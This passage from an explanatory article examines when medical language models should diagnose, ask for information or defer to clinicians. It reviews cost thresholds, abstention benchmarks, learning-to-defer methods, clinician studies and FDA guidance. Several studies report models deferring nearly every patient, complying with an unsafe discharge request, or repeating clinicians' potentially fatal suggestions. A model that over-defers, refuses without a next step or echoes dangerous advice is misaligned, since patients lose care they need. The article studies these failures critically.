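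The two studies also judged success differently. Suppose a model's choices imply a ratio of 5 by default and 7 after an instruction to use 10. In the July study, where instructions ranged from 0.01 to 100, 7 looks close to 10. By the May measure, the model has moved too little, covering only 49% of the distance on a log scale. Agreement between decisions and inferred costs was also higher in July, generally 80% to 100%, compared with 74% to 77% under the May cost prompts. However, models in the July study chose between two actions rather than three, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

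Reasoning helped in both studies. GPT-5 was easier to steer with high than with minimal reasoning in the May study, and reasoning also made the smaller triage models responsive in the July study. Newer models may account for some of the remaining difference, but no model appears in both studies, so the results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Adding a third option to the triage prompt, such as seeing a doctor within 48 hours at a stated cost, would show how much of the advantage depends on having only two choices.

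## Judging the deferrals

Stating costs in a prompt can change how often a model defers, but a hospital also needs to know whether the model defers the right patients. A model that sends a third of its cases to a cardiologist has the same deferral rate whether it sends the hardest third or a random third. Definitions of deferral also differ between studies, so their rates are hard to compare.

### Refusing, asking and transferring

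A model that gives no diagnosis may refuse to answer, ask for more information, or transfer the case to a clinician, such as a cardiologist, who then decides. A refusal uses nobody's time, but it leaves the patient without a next step and possibly without care. A question, such as whether the 58-year-old woman gets breathless on the stairs, takes a minute and helps only if the answer could change the decision. A transfer takes up the clinician's time and makes the patient wait, and it helps only if the clinician is likely to do better than the model.

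In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) describe a test case in which the model is told to write notes for sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics, although the child has fever, sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and other signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Refusing is safer than complying, but the best response would say that the child needs a surgeon. The study mainly measures whether a model commits to an answer too early, so a bare refusal and an urgent referral could both pass.

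### Measuring who gets deferred

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. Selective error is the error rate among those cases. Suppose a model would misdiagnose 20 of 100 invented patients if it had to diagnose them all, but it defers 30 of them to clinicians.

| | Patients | Model's answer wrong if forced |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the model | 70 | 8 |
| Deferred | 30 | 12 |

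Coverage is 70% and selective error is 8/70, or 11%. For the 30 patients the model deferred, 40% of its answers would have been wrong. If it had chosen the 30 at random, about 6 of its answers for them would have been wrong, and selective error would have stayed at 20%. The model is therefore good at identifying the patients it is likely to get wrong. Comparing its deferrals with random ones requires an answer for every deferred patient, which Yamin and colleagues get by using a two-step question.

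Selective error means little without coverage, because a model can lower it by answering only the easiest cases. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, therefore use a curve that shows both. They defer cases one at a time, starting with the one the model is least confident about, and plot the model's accuracy on the remaining cases. A flat curve means the model's confidence does not help locate its errors.

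The curve doesn't show what happens to the deferred patients. If the cardiologist misdiagnoses 5 of the 30, the total falls from 20 errors to 13. With 15 misdiagnoses it rises to 23, and the patients would have been better off without deferral, even though the model deferred the cases it diagnoses worst. This can happen because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for a doctor too. Most published tests don't measure what happens after deferral, so they can't detect this problem.

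### Giving models a choice between asking and deferring

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested asking and deferring as separate actions. They took 50 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients with known diagnoses, and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the facts in each record. This gave 200 states. In each, a model could diagnose the patient from a list of diseases, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. They didn't tell the model how much of the record it was seeing, since a model told that some facts were hidden might ask for that reason alone. If the model asked, it saw a list of the unrevealed questions and picked one. It then received the answer from the record and had to diagnose or defer.

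| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred at once | Asked when it had the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. In 45 of those, Qwen asked for more information while the other two gave a diagnosis. A test that offered only "diagnose" and "abstain" would have missed much of the difference between Gemini and GPT. Gemini withheld a diagnosis in 35% of states and GPT in 46.5%, but Gemini nearly always did so to ask a question, while GPT deferred more often than it asked. Some of the disagreement may come from the models' settings, since GPT ran with reasoning switched off and the others ran with their providers' defaults.

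Qwen output a request for more information in 25 of the 50 states where nothing was left to reveal. These requests weren't necessarily mistakes, because the model had no way to detect that the record was complete, and a doctor with the same facts might have wanted an X-ray. But a hospital using such a model would need a rule for handling requests for information that isn't available. Yang and Wu counted these states as unresolved, not as deferrals.

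The other 105 questions got answers. To test whether Qwen had chosen these questions well, Yang and Wu compared the answers with a random fact from the same hidden part of each record. Given the answers, Qwen diagnosed 71 patients, 46 correctly and 25 wrongly. Given the random facts, it diagnosed 60, 40 correctly and 20 wrongly. It made six more correct diagnoses and five more errors with the answers, but either difference could be due to chance.

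The totals also imply that Qwen was right in 86% of the states where it diagnosed at once (32 of 37), but in only 65% of those where it asked first. The patients it asked about were probably harder. Still, if it had judged well when one more fact would be enough to make a diagnosis, it would have deferred more of them to clinicians.

### Whether the third action pays

For comparison, Yang and Wu gave Qwen the same 200 states with only two actions, diagnosing and abstaining.

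| Outcome | Two actions | Three actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 | −27 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 | −2 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 | +29 |

The 92 states without a diagnosis consist of 67 deferrals and the 25 unanswerable questions. The number of errors changed little, but many individual results changed, some for the better and some for the worse. With three actions, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, either by deferring or by finding the right answer, but it also lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. Of the 63 abstentions, 15 became diagnoses. The main text describes these 15 as correct, but the appendix defines the group as any diagnosis, right or wrong.

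The totals show that little of the improvement came from better diagnoses. Qwen kept 62 of its correct diagnoses and ended with 78, so 16 were new. If all 15 former abstentions were among them, only one of the 14 avoided errors became a correct diagnosis, and Qwen left the other 13 patients to a clinician.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the penalties. Let E be the penalty for a wrong diagnosis and N the penalty for giving none, with no penalty for a correct one. The total penalty is 32E + 63N with two actions and 30E + 92N with three. The third action therefore lowers the total only if 2E is greater than 29N, that is, if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is more than 14.5 times the penalty for giving none. In the heart example, where deferral has a penalty of 0.5, the penalty is twice as large for a false alarm and eight times as large for a missed disease, so both ratios are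 well below 14.5. The calculation also assigns no penalty to the 105 answered questions.

The figure of 14.5 is very uncertain, because the change in errors was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 fewer errors to 9 more. With 15 fewer errors and the same 29 extra non-decisions, the third action would be worthwhile if an error were at least about twice as bad as a non-decision. With no reduction in errors, it would never be worthwhile. The loss of correct diagnoses is much less likely to be due to chance.

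Asking for information doesn't seem to have reduced the errors. When Qwen had the full record, its wrong diagnoses fell from 9 to 2, but there were no further facts to ask for, so it avoided errors mainly by not giving a diagnosis. In the 150 states with facts still to reveal, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28. The increase is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that one extra question makes this model safer.

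### Tests that find too little abstention

Other researchers have tested abstention by removing either a fact or the correct option from medical exam questions, so that they can't be answered. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to delete key details from questions for a benchmark called MedAbstain. They tested models on the original and shortened versions, each with and without an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that is designed to include the correct one at least 90% of the time and is larger when the model is less certain.

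Offering the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting details did. The method could explain part of this, since the extra option is one more answer the set can include. Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often models abstained, and Qwen models abstained slightly less often when their built-in reasoning was on.

Human reviewers judged that abstaining was medically appropriate for 78% of the shortened questions they labelled. The model abstained on only 13% of those, so it usually answered when it should have abstained. When it did abstain, it was right to do so 71% of the time. The published percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention. The model would have abstained on 7 of the 49, 5 times appropriately. The low rate of abstention is clear even in so small a sample, but with only 7 abstentions, the 71% could easily have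 been much higher or lower.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option and added "I abstain", which the prompt presented as a safety-critical choice. On this benchmark, MedQAbstain, leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answer options. The options alone don't show which diagnosis fits the patient, so this result is hard to explain as justified confidence. It may instead reflect a tendency to always answer exam questions.

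Handler and colleagues found the same tendency in five models. When the correct option was missing, the models picked an answer 53% to 82% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to abstain. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average rate from about 70% to 48%. It lowered four models' accuracy on answerable questions by only about 1 percentage point. Grok 3's rate of picking an answer when the correct option was missing fell the most, but it also lost more accuracy on answerable questions.

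On their open-ended questions, the models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases when a patient's message lacked important details but contained no sign of danger. When the message suggested an emergency, they did so in 5% to 36%. Language models scored these answers, so the exact rates are less reliable than the difference between the two groups. That difference suggests the models respond more to signs of danger than to missing information.

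### Why other studies find too much deferral

These results seem to contradict those of Yamin and colleagues, who found that several models deferred almost every patient on some tasks, but differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement. An exam question describes a patient in detail and lists abstention beside several plausible diagnoses. Yamin's prompt gives a few facts in one sentence and has the model first report whether it can decide, then give a diagnosis. A model may reasonably assign high confidence to the detailed case and low confidence to the short one. The example reply in Yamin's prompt shows a deferral, which may also raise the deferral rate.

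Removing the correct option also tests whether a model can reject all the remaining ones, not only whether it is uncertain. A model that recognizes the disease and doesn't see it listed should be confident that every option is wrong. It should answer "None of the above", because "I don't know" would be untrue. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tried three wordings of the fallback option on difficult real cases from a medical journal, with the correct answer removed and three wrong ones left.

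| Wording of the option | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| "None of the Above" | over 50% |
| "I don't know" | 25% |
| "I need assistance" | 20% |

Picking at random among the four options would give 25%. Guo and colleagues interpret the drop as reluctance to give up authority, but a model that took the wording literally would show some of the same pattern. Either way, a hospital can't assume a model that readily rejects wrong answers will also ask for help.

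The number of available actions also affects how often a model gives a diagnosis. With the same initial evidence, Qwen gave no diagnosis in 32% of Yang and Wu's states when it had two actions and 46% when it had three. In the May study, putting a probability in the prompt made the model give a diagnosis more often, even when the probability was the model's own.

The two groups of studies also judge deferral by different standards. In the exam questions, giving a diagnosis is always wrong once the correct option has been removed. Yamin's basic prompt doesn't specify how bad each outcome would be, so always deferring is unhelpful but not necessarily irrational. The same model could defer too rarely on one test and too often on the other. To separate the causes, a researcher could give one model the same patient cases in both formats, with short and detailed descriptions and with each wording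 of the deferral option. Until someone does this, a hospital can trust only a deferral rate measured with its own prompt and patients.

### Taking the clinician's accuracy into account

All these tests ask whether the model is unsure. A better reason to defer is that someone else would do better, which is the basis of a method called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider a system that either predicts the answer or passes the case to an expert. If all errors cost the same and consulting the expert is free, the best rule is to defer when

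the highest probability of any answer ≤ the probability that the expert is right,

with both probabilities based on what the system knows about the case. Chow's rule for rejecting printed characters compares the machine's confidence with a fixed limit. Here the limit changes from case to case. If a model is 70% sure that a patient is well, and the cardiologist is right about 90% of such patients, it should defer. If the cardiologist is right about only 60% of them, the model should answer, although it is no more certain than before.

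Mozannar and Sontag train a system to follow this rule by treating deferral as one more possible answer. The system divides a total of 1 among the diagnoses and the option to defer. Write s_y for the share given to the correct diagnosis and s_defer for the share given to deferral. The loss for each training case is

−ln(s_y) − ln(s_defer) if the expert was right, and −ln(s_y) if the expert was wrong.

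The system is therefore rewarded for giving deferral a larger share only when the expert was right. For patients who are well with 70% probability and whom the expert diagnoses correctly 90% of the time, the best shares are 0.7/1.9 for "well", 0.3/1.9 for "ill" and 0.9/1.9 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, as the rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, in general, minimizing the average loss leads to the best rule if the system is flexible enough to represent it.

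A less flexible system also benefits from learning to diagnose and to defer together. Suppose a simple model can't fit younger and older patients equally well, and the cardiologist is excellent with the older ones. Training the model for overall accuracy results in a compromise between the two groups. Training it together with the decision to defer lets it fit the younger patients better and leave the older ones to the cardiologist. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models this way for a scientific discovery task and a medical diagnosis task. In both, the human–machine teams did better than people or machines alone.

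When some errors are worse than others, the model should defer if referral has a lower expected loss than immediate diagnosis. For the woman with a 30% probability of heart disease, immediate diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.7. If, among patients like her, the cardiologist misses 5% of those who are ill and wrongly diagnoses 10% of those who are well, the expected loss from the cardiologist's mistakes is 0.3 × 0.05 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.10 × 1, or 0.13. If the cardiologist's time and the delay add 0.3, the expected loss from referral is 0.43, so referring her is the better choice. If the only doctor available makes each kind of mistake 30% of the time, the expected loss from referral, including the same 0.3, is 0.87, and the model should diagnose her itself.

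Learned deferral needs training cases that record both the patient's true condition and the clinician's decision, and few hospitals have such data. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) applies the method to classifying clinical texts, but it passes uncertain cases to a larger language model instead of a clinician. The larger model's answers are easy to collect, although the method still needs labelled examples. For one of the paper's two tasks, language models produced most of the labels. One of them was from the same family as the model that receives the deferred cases, so the labels may be biased towards that model's answers.

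Defining the correct answer as whatever the clinician did causes a different problem, because the clinician can then never be wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tests a system that recommends epilepsy drugs and flags low-confidence visits for a specialist. It counts a recommendation as correct if it matches the treating physician's prescription, which may depend on what the patient could afford or the clinic had in stock. A system trained to defer under that standard would pass on every visit unless it were penalized for using the physician's time. The study also chose its confidence thresholds after the fact to show how accuracy rises as coverage falls. A clinic would have to set its threshold in advance and recheck it as its patients changed.

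### Passing on reasons with the case

When a model defers, the clinician usually receives only the case. Strong and colleagues propose guided deferral, in which a language model that reads medical reports also passes on the best reason for a diagnosis, the best reason against it, and its probability. In one example, an MRI report describes a narrowed opening in the spine that is pressing on a nerve, but doesn't name the disorder, foraminal stenosis. The model gives the narrowing as the reason for the diagnosis and the missing name as the reason against it, and puts the probability at 60%.

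The system measures confidence as twice the distance between the probability and 50%, so a probability of 60% gives a confidence of 0.2. It defers cases whose confidence is below a chosen level, so a level of 0.4 would defer every case with a probability between 30% and 70%. This rule treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, but a hospital could keep the written guidance and replace the rule with thresholds based on how harmful it considers each error.

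Guidance also changes what the hospital has to measure. A clinician who reads the model's reasons may notice something new or be misled by a bad argument, so the accuracy that matters for deferral is the clinician's accuracy with the guidance. The hospital can't measure this from records made before the system was introduced.

### How to label the right action

DDXPlus includes the correct diagnosis for each patient but not whether a model should have diagnosed, asked or deferred. Yang and Wu therefore don't count any deferral as right or wrong. MedAbstain's reviewers judged whether abstaining was appropriate, but only for a small set of exam questions and without considering who would take over the case. None of the datasets discussed here labels when a model should hand a patient to a clinician.

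Clinicians are the obvious source of such labels, but they may not agree on what counts as a deferral. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, a clinician reviewed 16 free-text triage answers. Two language models classified one answer as advice to stay at home, which was the official label. The clinician considered it an appropriate deferral, because the illness needed time to become apparent. The models classified another answer as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The clinician considered that a deferral too, but an inappropriate one, because the patient needed urgent care.

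The right action depends on the losses involved and on who is available, so even clinicians who agreed completely couldn't give each case a permanent label. Suppose the model can ask the woman about breathlessness, which adds a loss of 0.1. Among patients like her, 70% of the ill and 20% of the well would say yes. A yes raises her probability of disease to 60%, and the model diagnoses her. A no lowers it to 14%, and the model clears her if it can't defer or if deferring would add too much loss. The expected loss is 0.14 from false alarms and 0.36 from missed disease, so with the 0.1 for asking, the total is 0.60.

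| Action | Cardiologist's time and delay cost 0.3 | Cardiologist's time and delay cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose now | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask, then diagnose or clear | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Transfer to the cardiologist | 0.43 | 0.63 |

When the cardiologist becomes busier, the right action changes from transferring the case to asking a question, although nothing about the woman has changed. A useful dataset would therefore record the information needed to work out the right action, instead of labelling one action as right. For each patient, it would contain the model's probability and forced answer, the answers to the questions it might ask, the independent decisions of several clinicians who hadn't seen the model's output, the time they took, and the eventual diagnosis. Any hospital could then enter its own weights for errors and clinicians' time, and find the best action for each group of similar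 patients. Judging a decision by a single patient's outcome would be misleading, since a sensible decision can still end badly.

A hospital could collect most of this by running the model in the background while clinicians treat patients as usual. The hardest part would be getting the true diagnosis for everyone. If patients get an echocardiogram only when a clinician suspects heart disease, the data will omit the cases that clinicians miss, and deferring to clinicians will look safer than it is. Scanning a random sample of the patients whom clinicians had cleared would correct this, and would also show how often the model was right when its diagnosis differed from the clinician's.

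## Using the probabilities and recommendations in patient care

Suppose a 46-year-old man has an ECG with a mild abnormality, and a model outputs a 15% probability of structural heart disease along with the advice "no disease". Whether that advice fits the probability depends on the loss assigned to each possible outcome. The table shows the expected loss of each action, with the loss from a false alarm set at 1 throughout.

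| Cost of a missed disease | Cost of deferral | Clear | Diagnose | Defer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not available | 0.60 | 0.85 | – | Clear |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Clear |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 10 | not available | 1.50 | 0.85 | – | Diagnose |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Defer |

Without deferral, "no disease" is the right advice as long as a missed disease is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (0.85 / 0.15). Among 100 men like him, about 15 would go home with undetected disease if a clinic cleared them all, and about 85 would get treatment they didn't need if it diagnosed them all. The advice depends on how the model weighed these two results, which the clinician can't tell from the output.

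### What to show the clinician

If the screen shows only "15%", the clinician has to weigh the consequences of each option. The clinician can also adjust the number for facts the model never received, such as a family history. But the number must be calibrated for the hospital's own patients, and a busy reader may take 15% to mean "low" without comparing it with any threshold. The clinician also doesn't see the model's recommended action, which for most models in the tests of sufficiency carried information about the illness beyond the stated probability.

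If the clinician sees only "no disease", a man with a 1% estimated probability of disease looks the same as a man with a 19% estimate, and the clinician has no estimate to adjust.

A clinician who sees both outputs can notice a conflict but may not be able to resolve it. Suppose the man's 15% came with the advice to treat him as a heart patient. The model might be treating a missed disease as more than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which is sound if the hospital agrees. The advice might instead reflect a detail of the record that the probability didn't, in which case the true risk is probably higher than 15%. Or the two answers might differ by chance, which the clinician could check by asking both questions again. An apparent match can do more harm than a conflict, because nobody investigates it. "15%, no disease" looks consistent but is the wrong advice in a hospital with costs of 1,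 4 and 0.5.

Clinicians can check the advice if they also see the penalties it assumes for each error and whether it assumes that referral is available. For example, the screen might show a 15% risk, a missed disease counted as four false alarms, no referral available, and therefore a recommendation of "no disease". A clinician who could refer the patient to a cardiologist would see that the referral assumption was wrong. The hospital should set the penalties rather than the model, because models often don't act on the penalties they set themselves. Ordinary software can apply the hospital's penalties to the model's stated probability and show the result beside the model's own recommendation. If the two differ, someone should review the case.

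The arithmetic favours this last display but doesn't show how clinicians would respond to it. None of the studies of clinicians discussed below compares the four displays.

### Clinicians working with a model

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on written cases from two earlier studies. Those studies had compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only their usual resources, such as internet searches. The table gives median scores.

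| | Diagnosis, six cases | Management, five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 86% |

In diagnosis, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points, although GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided physicians. In management, physicians with GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone. So physicians sometimes use good advice well, and the small gain in diagnosis may depend on the task. With so few cases, even large differences are uncertain. For example, o1-preview's estimated advantage over unaided physicians in diagnosis was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41.

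A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), 58 physicians were randomly assigned to review six cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for the others, and less experienced physicians gained most. The unaided group's low score may have left more room for improvement than in the GPT-4 diagnosis study, but the two studies also differed in their cases and participants. The model alone did better than the physicians who used it, though the physicians did better in about a third of cases.

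Brodeur's team also compared second opinions from o1 and two attending physicians on 79 real patients at an emergency department in Boston. Two other physicians rated each list of possible diagnoses without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 found the correct or a very close diagnosis for 52 patients, and the attending physicians did so for 43 and 38. By the time of admission, the gap had narrowed to three patients, with 63 for o1 and 60 for the better physician. These opinions played no part in the patients' care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often more about where a patient should go and what to do immediately than about naming the disease, and they call for prospective trials.

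### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Average scores can rise even when the advice does harm in some cases. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They recruited 162 people online who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change the answer. Across the 939 results, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but an average of 2.81% of answers across the models changed from right to wrong.

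The table separates the cases in which the model's own answer was right from those in which it was wrong.

| Change after reading the analysis | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who were right switched to a wrong answer | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Participants who were wrong switched to the right answer | 36.4% | 17.4% |

Participants ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. When they were wrong and the model was right, almost two-thirds still finished with a wrong answer. Some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the model, since people also change their minds when they reread a question. Cheng and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the questions without reading an analysis, so the number of such changes is unknown. The difference between 10.3% and 5.6%, about 5 percentage points, is a rough estimate of the extra harm from a wrong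 answer.

The study can't rank the leading models by harm because the numbers of harmful changes appear too small. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.4% is consistent with two harmful changes among 82 answers, and DeepSeek V3.1's 3.7% is consistent with three among 81. The participants' initial accuracy suggests that many were less expert than practising doctors.

But expertise doesn't prevent over-reliance. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked senior surgeons to rate five models' answers to 15 complex surgical cases, then let them revise their ratings after seeing reference answers written by other senior surgeons. The surgeons changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so they had more often overlooked a fault than a merit. Some may have just deferred to the reference answers.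 The surgeons were also judging text, not treating patients, so the study shows that experts miss errors in model answers but not how often they would act on them.

Clinicians can also affect the model's answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 difficult cases from a medical journal, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. Expert reasoning raised the rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain came from copying, because the expert's list contained the answer. Misleading reasoning, which omitted the correct diagnosis, lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, the drop was 10.4 points when the model did no reasoning of its own and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at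 its higher reasoning settings.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the misleading clinician's proposals that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 25.9%. Keeping only the proposals that appeared in more than half of 20 repeated runs cut the average repetition rate across all models from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the models that the clinician was unsure helped three of them recover lost accuracy. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before typing in a diagnosis, because a model that agrees afterward may only be copying the clinician.

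### Displaying uncertainty

Seeing a model's probabilities might help clinicians decide when to trust it, but none of these studies randomly assigned whether clinicians saw them. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Maximin Lange and colleagues saw models assign the same numerical confidence to textbook cases and to patients unlike those the models had been validated on. A clinician who trusted that number would be misled most about unusual patients, for whom advice is most valuable.

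Lange's team proposes BODHI, a framework that makes a model present several possible diagnoses and ask for missing information. It raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. The team has tested it only on written cases. Yang and Wu's results for Qwen showed that more questions don't necessarily lead to better diagnoses.

### Whether wording alone can push a decision

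A model can state a probability correctly but describe it in a way that leads the reader to the wrong action. Cheng and colleagues call this rhetorical misalignment, and define it as the loss that occurs when a person reading a model's text makes worse decisions than a rational reader would with the same information.

Participants' explanations give some support to the idea. One had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem, then switched after the model mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. In 58.9% of the classified explanations, the participant deferred to the model as a reliable or expert source, but that describes trust in the model more than an effect of its wording. Participants also wrote their explanations after learning the correct answer, which could have affected their memory of why they switched.

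To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues gave all the models the same pool of facts to present. They then used DeepSeek V3.1 to simulate two readers, one told to reason like a careful statistician and the other to show common human biases. With GPT-5.1's texts, the careful reader was right 92.3% of the time and the biased reader 91.9%. With texts from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 80.1% and 74.0%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can change decisions, mainly with smaller models.

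Some models probably dropped or distorted facts rather than just wording them differently. If every text had contained the same information, the careful reader should have been about equally accurate with all of them, but its accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%.

The study also didn't collect the models' probabilities, so it can't show that wording pushed anyone towards a decision that the model's own probability contradicts. A direct test would give all clinicians the man's 15% probability of heart disease and the hospital's costs, but randomly vary the accompanying sentence. Some would read that heart disease is unlikely, and others that about one in seven such patients has it. Since the best action is the same for both groups, any difference in what they did would be due to the wording. Until then, a hospital can reduce the risk by using one fixed sentence for the probability and keeping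 the model's free text on a separate screen.

### Deferral when nobody is free

Deferral works only if a clinician can take the case. If a model sends a cardiologist 12 patients a day and the cardiologist can see 10, the queue grows by two a day. After 20 working days it contains 40 patients, and a newly deferred patient waits four days. Deferral now does more harm, but a model whose prompt sets a fixed penalty of 0.5 for deferring will keep deferring as before.

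The hospital can raise the penalty for deferral until the number of deferrals matches the cardiologist's time. With penalties of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case, raising the deferral penalty from 0.5 to 0.7 narrows the deferred range from 12.5–50% to 17.5–30%. The model then clears the man at 15% instead of deferring him, although his risk hasn't changed. The patients still deferred include those near 20%, for whom an immediate decision has the highest expected loss. Reserving deferral for patients near 50%, about whom the model is least sure, would use the cardiologist's time less well if the cardiologist were equally accurate with both groups.

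A cardiologist with 40 patients waiting may glance at the model's forced answer and approve it, in which case the model has in effect made the decision it was supposed to defer. Hiding that answer until the cardiologist has recorded an opinion would prevent this but slow the review. The hospital should also decide in advance what happens to a patient nobody has reviewed by a set time.

When a patient consults a chatbot at home, no clinician receives the case. A patient told to see a cardiologist has to judge the urgency, find an appointment and perhaps pay for it. For someone who can't do these things, the advice is in effect a refusal. A useful answer would include where to go and how soon, what to do if no appointment is available, and which symptoms mean going to an emergency department immediately.

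Patients are also ill-equipped to correct a model's mistakes. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that a model's help may not improve lay people's ability to identify a condition or choose where to seek care, even when the model does well alone. A chatbot's developer therefore can't assume that the model will do as well with users as it did when tested without them, or that deferring is always the safe choice.

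### Who chooses the costs

If nobody specifies how to weigh missed diagnoses against unnecessary referrals, the model's training determines it, so the developer has in effect chosen, perhaps unintentionally. The case for letting the developer choose deliberately is that it can test one setting thoroughly and patients in different hospitals would get the same advice. But the developer doesn't know how long patients at each hospital wait for an echocardiogram, and fear of lawsuits might lead it to favour referral however long the wait.

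A hospital knows its waiting times and is responsible for its patients' care. It can also make sure that two men with the same 15% risk get the same advice whichever doctor is on duty. But it may save money by referring fewer patients, so someone who isn't responsible for the budget should review its choice of when to refer.

The clinician knows things that no general policy covers, such as whether a patient is too frail for surgery. But if every clinician weighs the harms of possible errors differently, similar patients get different care for no medical reason, and an auditor can't tell whether a decision reflects a mistake or the clinician's preference.

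The patient is the one harmed by a missed disease or an unnecessary treatment, so he has the strongest claim to judge how much worse one is than the other. A clinician could explain that 15 of 100 people like him have the disease, and ask how many unnecessary treatments he would accept to prevent one missed case. If he says eight, the threshold is 1/9, or 11%. His 15% risk is above that, so he should have the treatment. He has a weaker claim to decide how much weight to give the cardiologist's time, because other patients wait longer when he uses it.

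This suggests dividing the choice according to who bears the consequences. The hospital would set the penalty for deferral and a permitted range for how many times worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, and the patient and clinician would choose a value within that range. If the range is 2 to 10 and deferral is not an option, the threshold for treatment lies between 9% and 33%. Whatever value they choose, a patient with a 5% probability of disease is cleared and one with a 40% probability is treated. Only patients in between, like the man at 15%, need to discuss the choice with their clinician. The arrangement rests on a moral judgement about whose interests count, and none of the studies of clinicians above tested the arrangement.

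### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the duty to explain a recommendation arises mainly as a condition for avoiding regulation. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions:

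- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG waveform.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software.

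The conditions are set by law, but the FDA's guidance on how to meet them isn't binding. For the last condition, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the intended users and patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software, including the data and the results of validation studies. The FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

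These recommendations don't cover the costs of errors or whether the software's recommendation follows from its stated probability. But the FDA adds that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software's logic applied to the patient. Showing the threshold and the error costs behind it would be a natural way to explain this.

The advice about the man would probably not qualify for the exclusion, because "no disease" is a specific diagnostic output and so fails the condition about supporting a decision. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but a 15% chance of heart disease is hard to describe as highly improbable.

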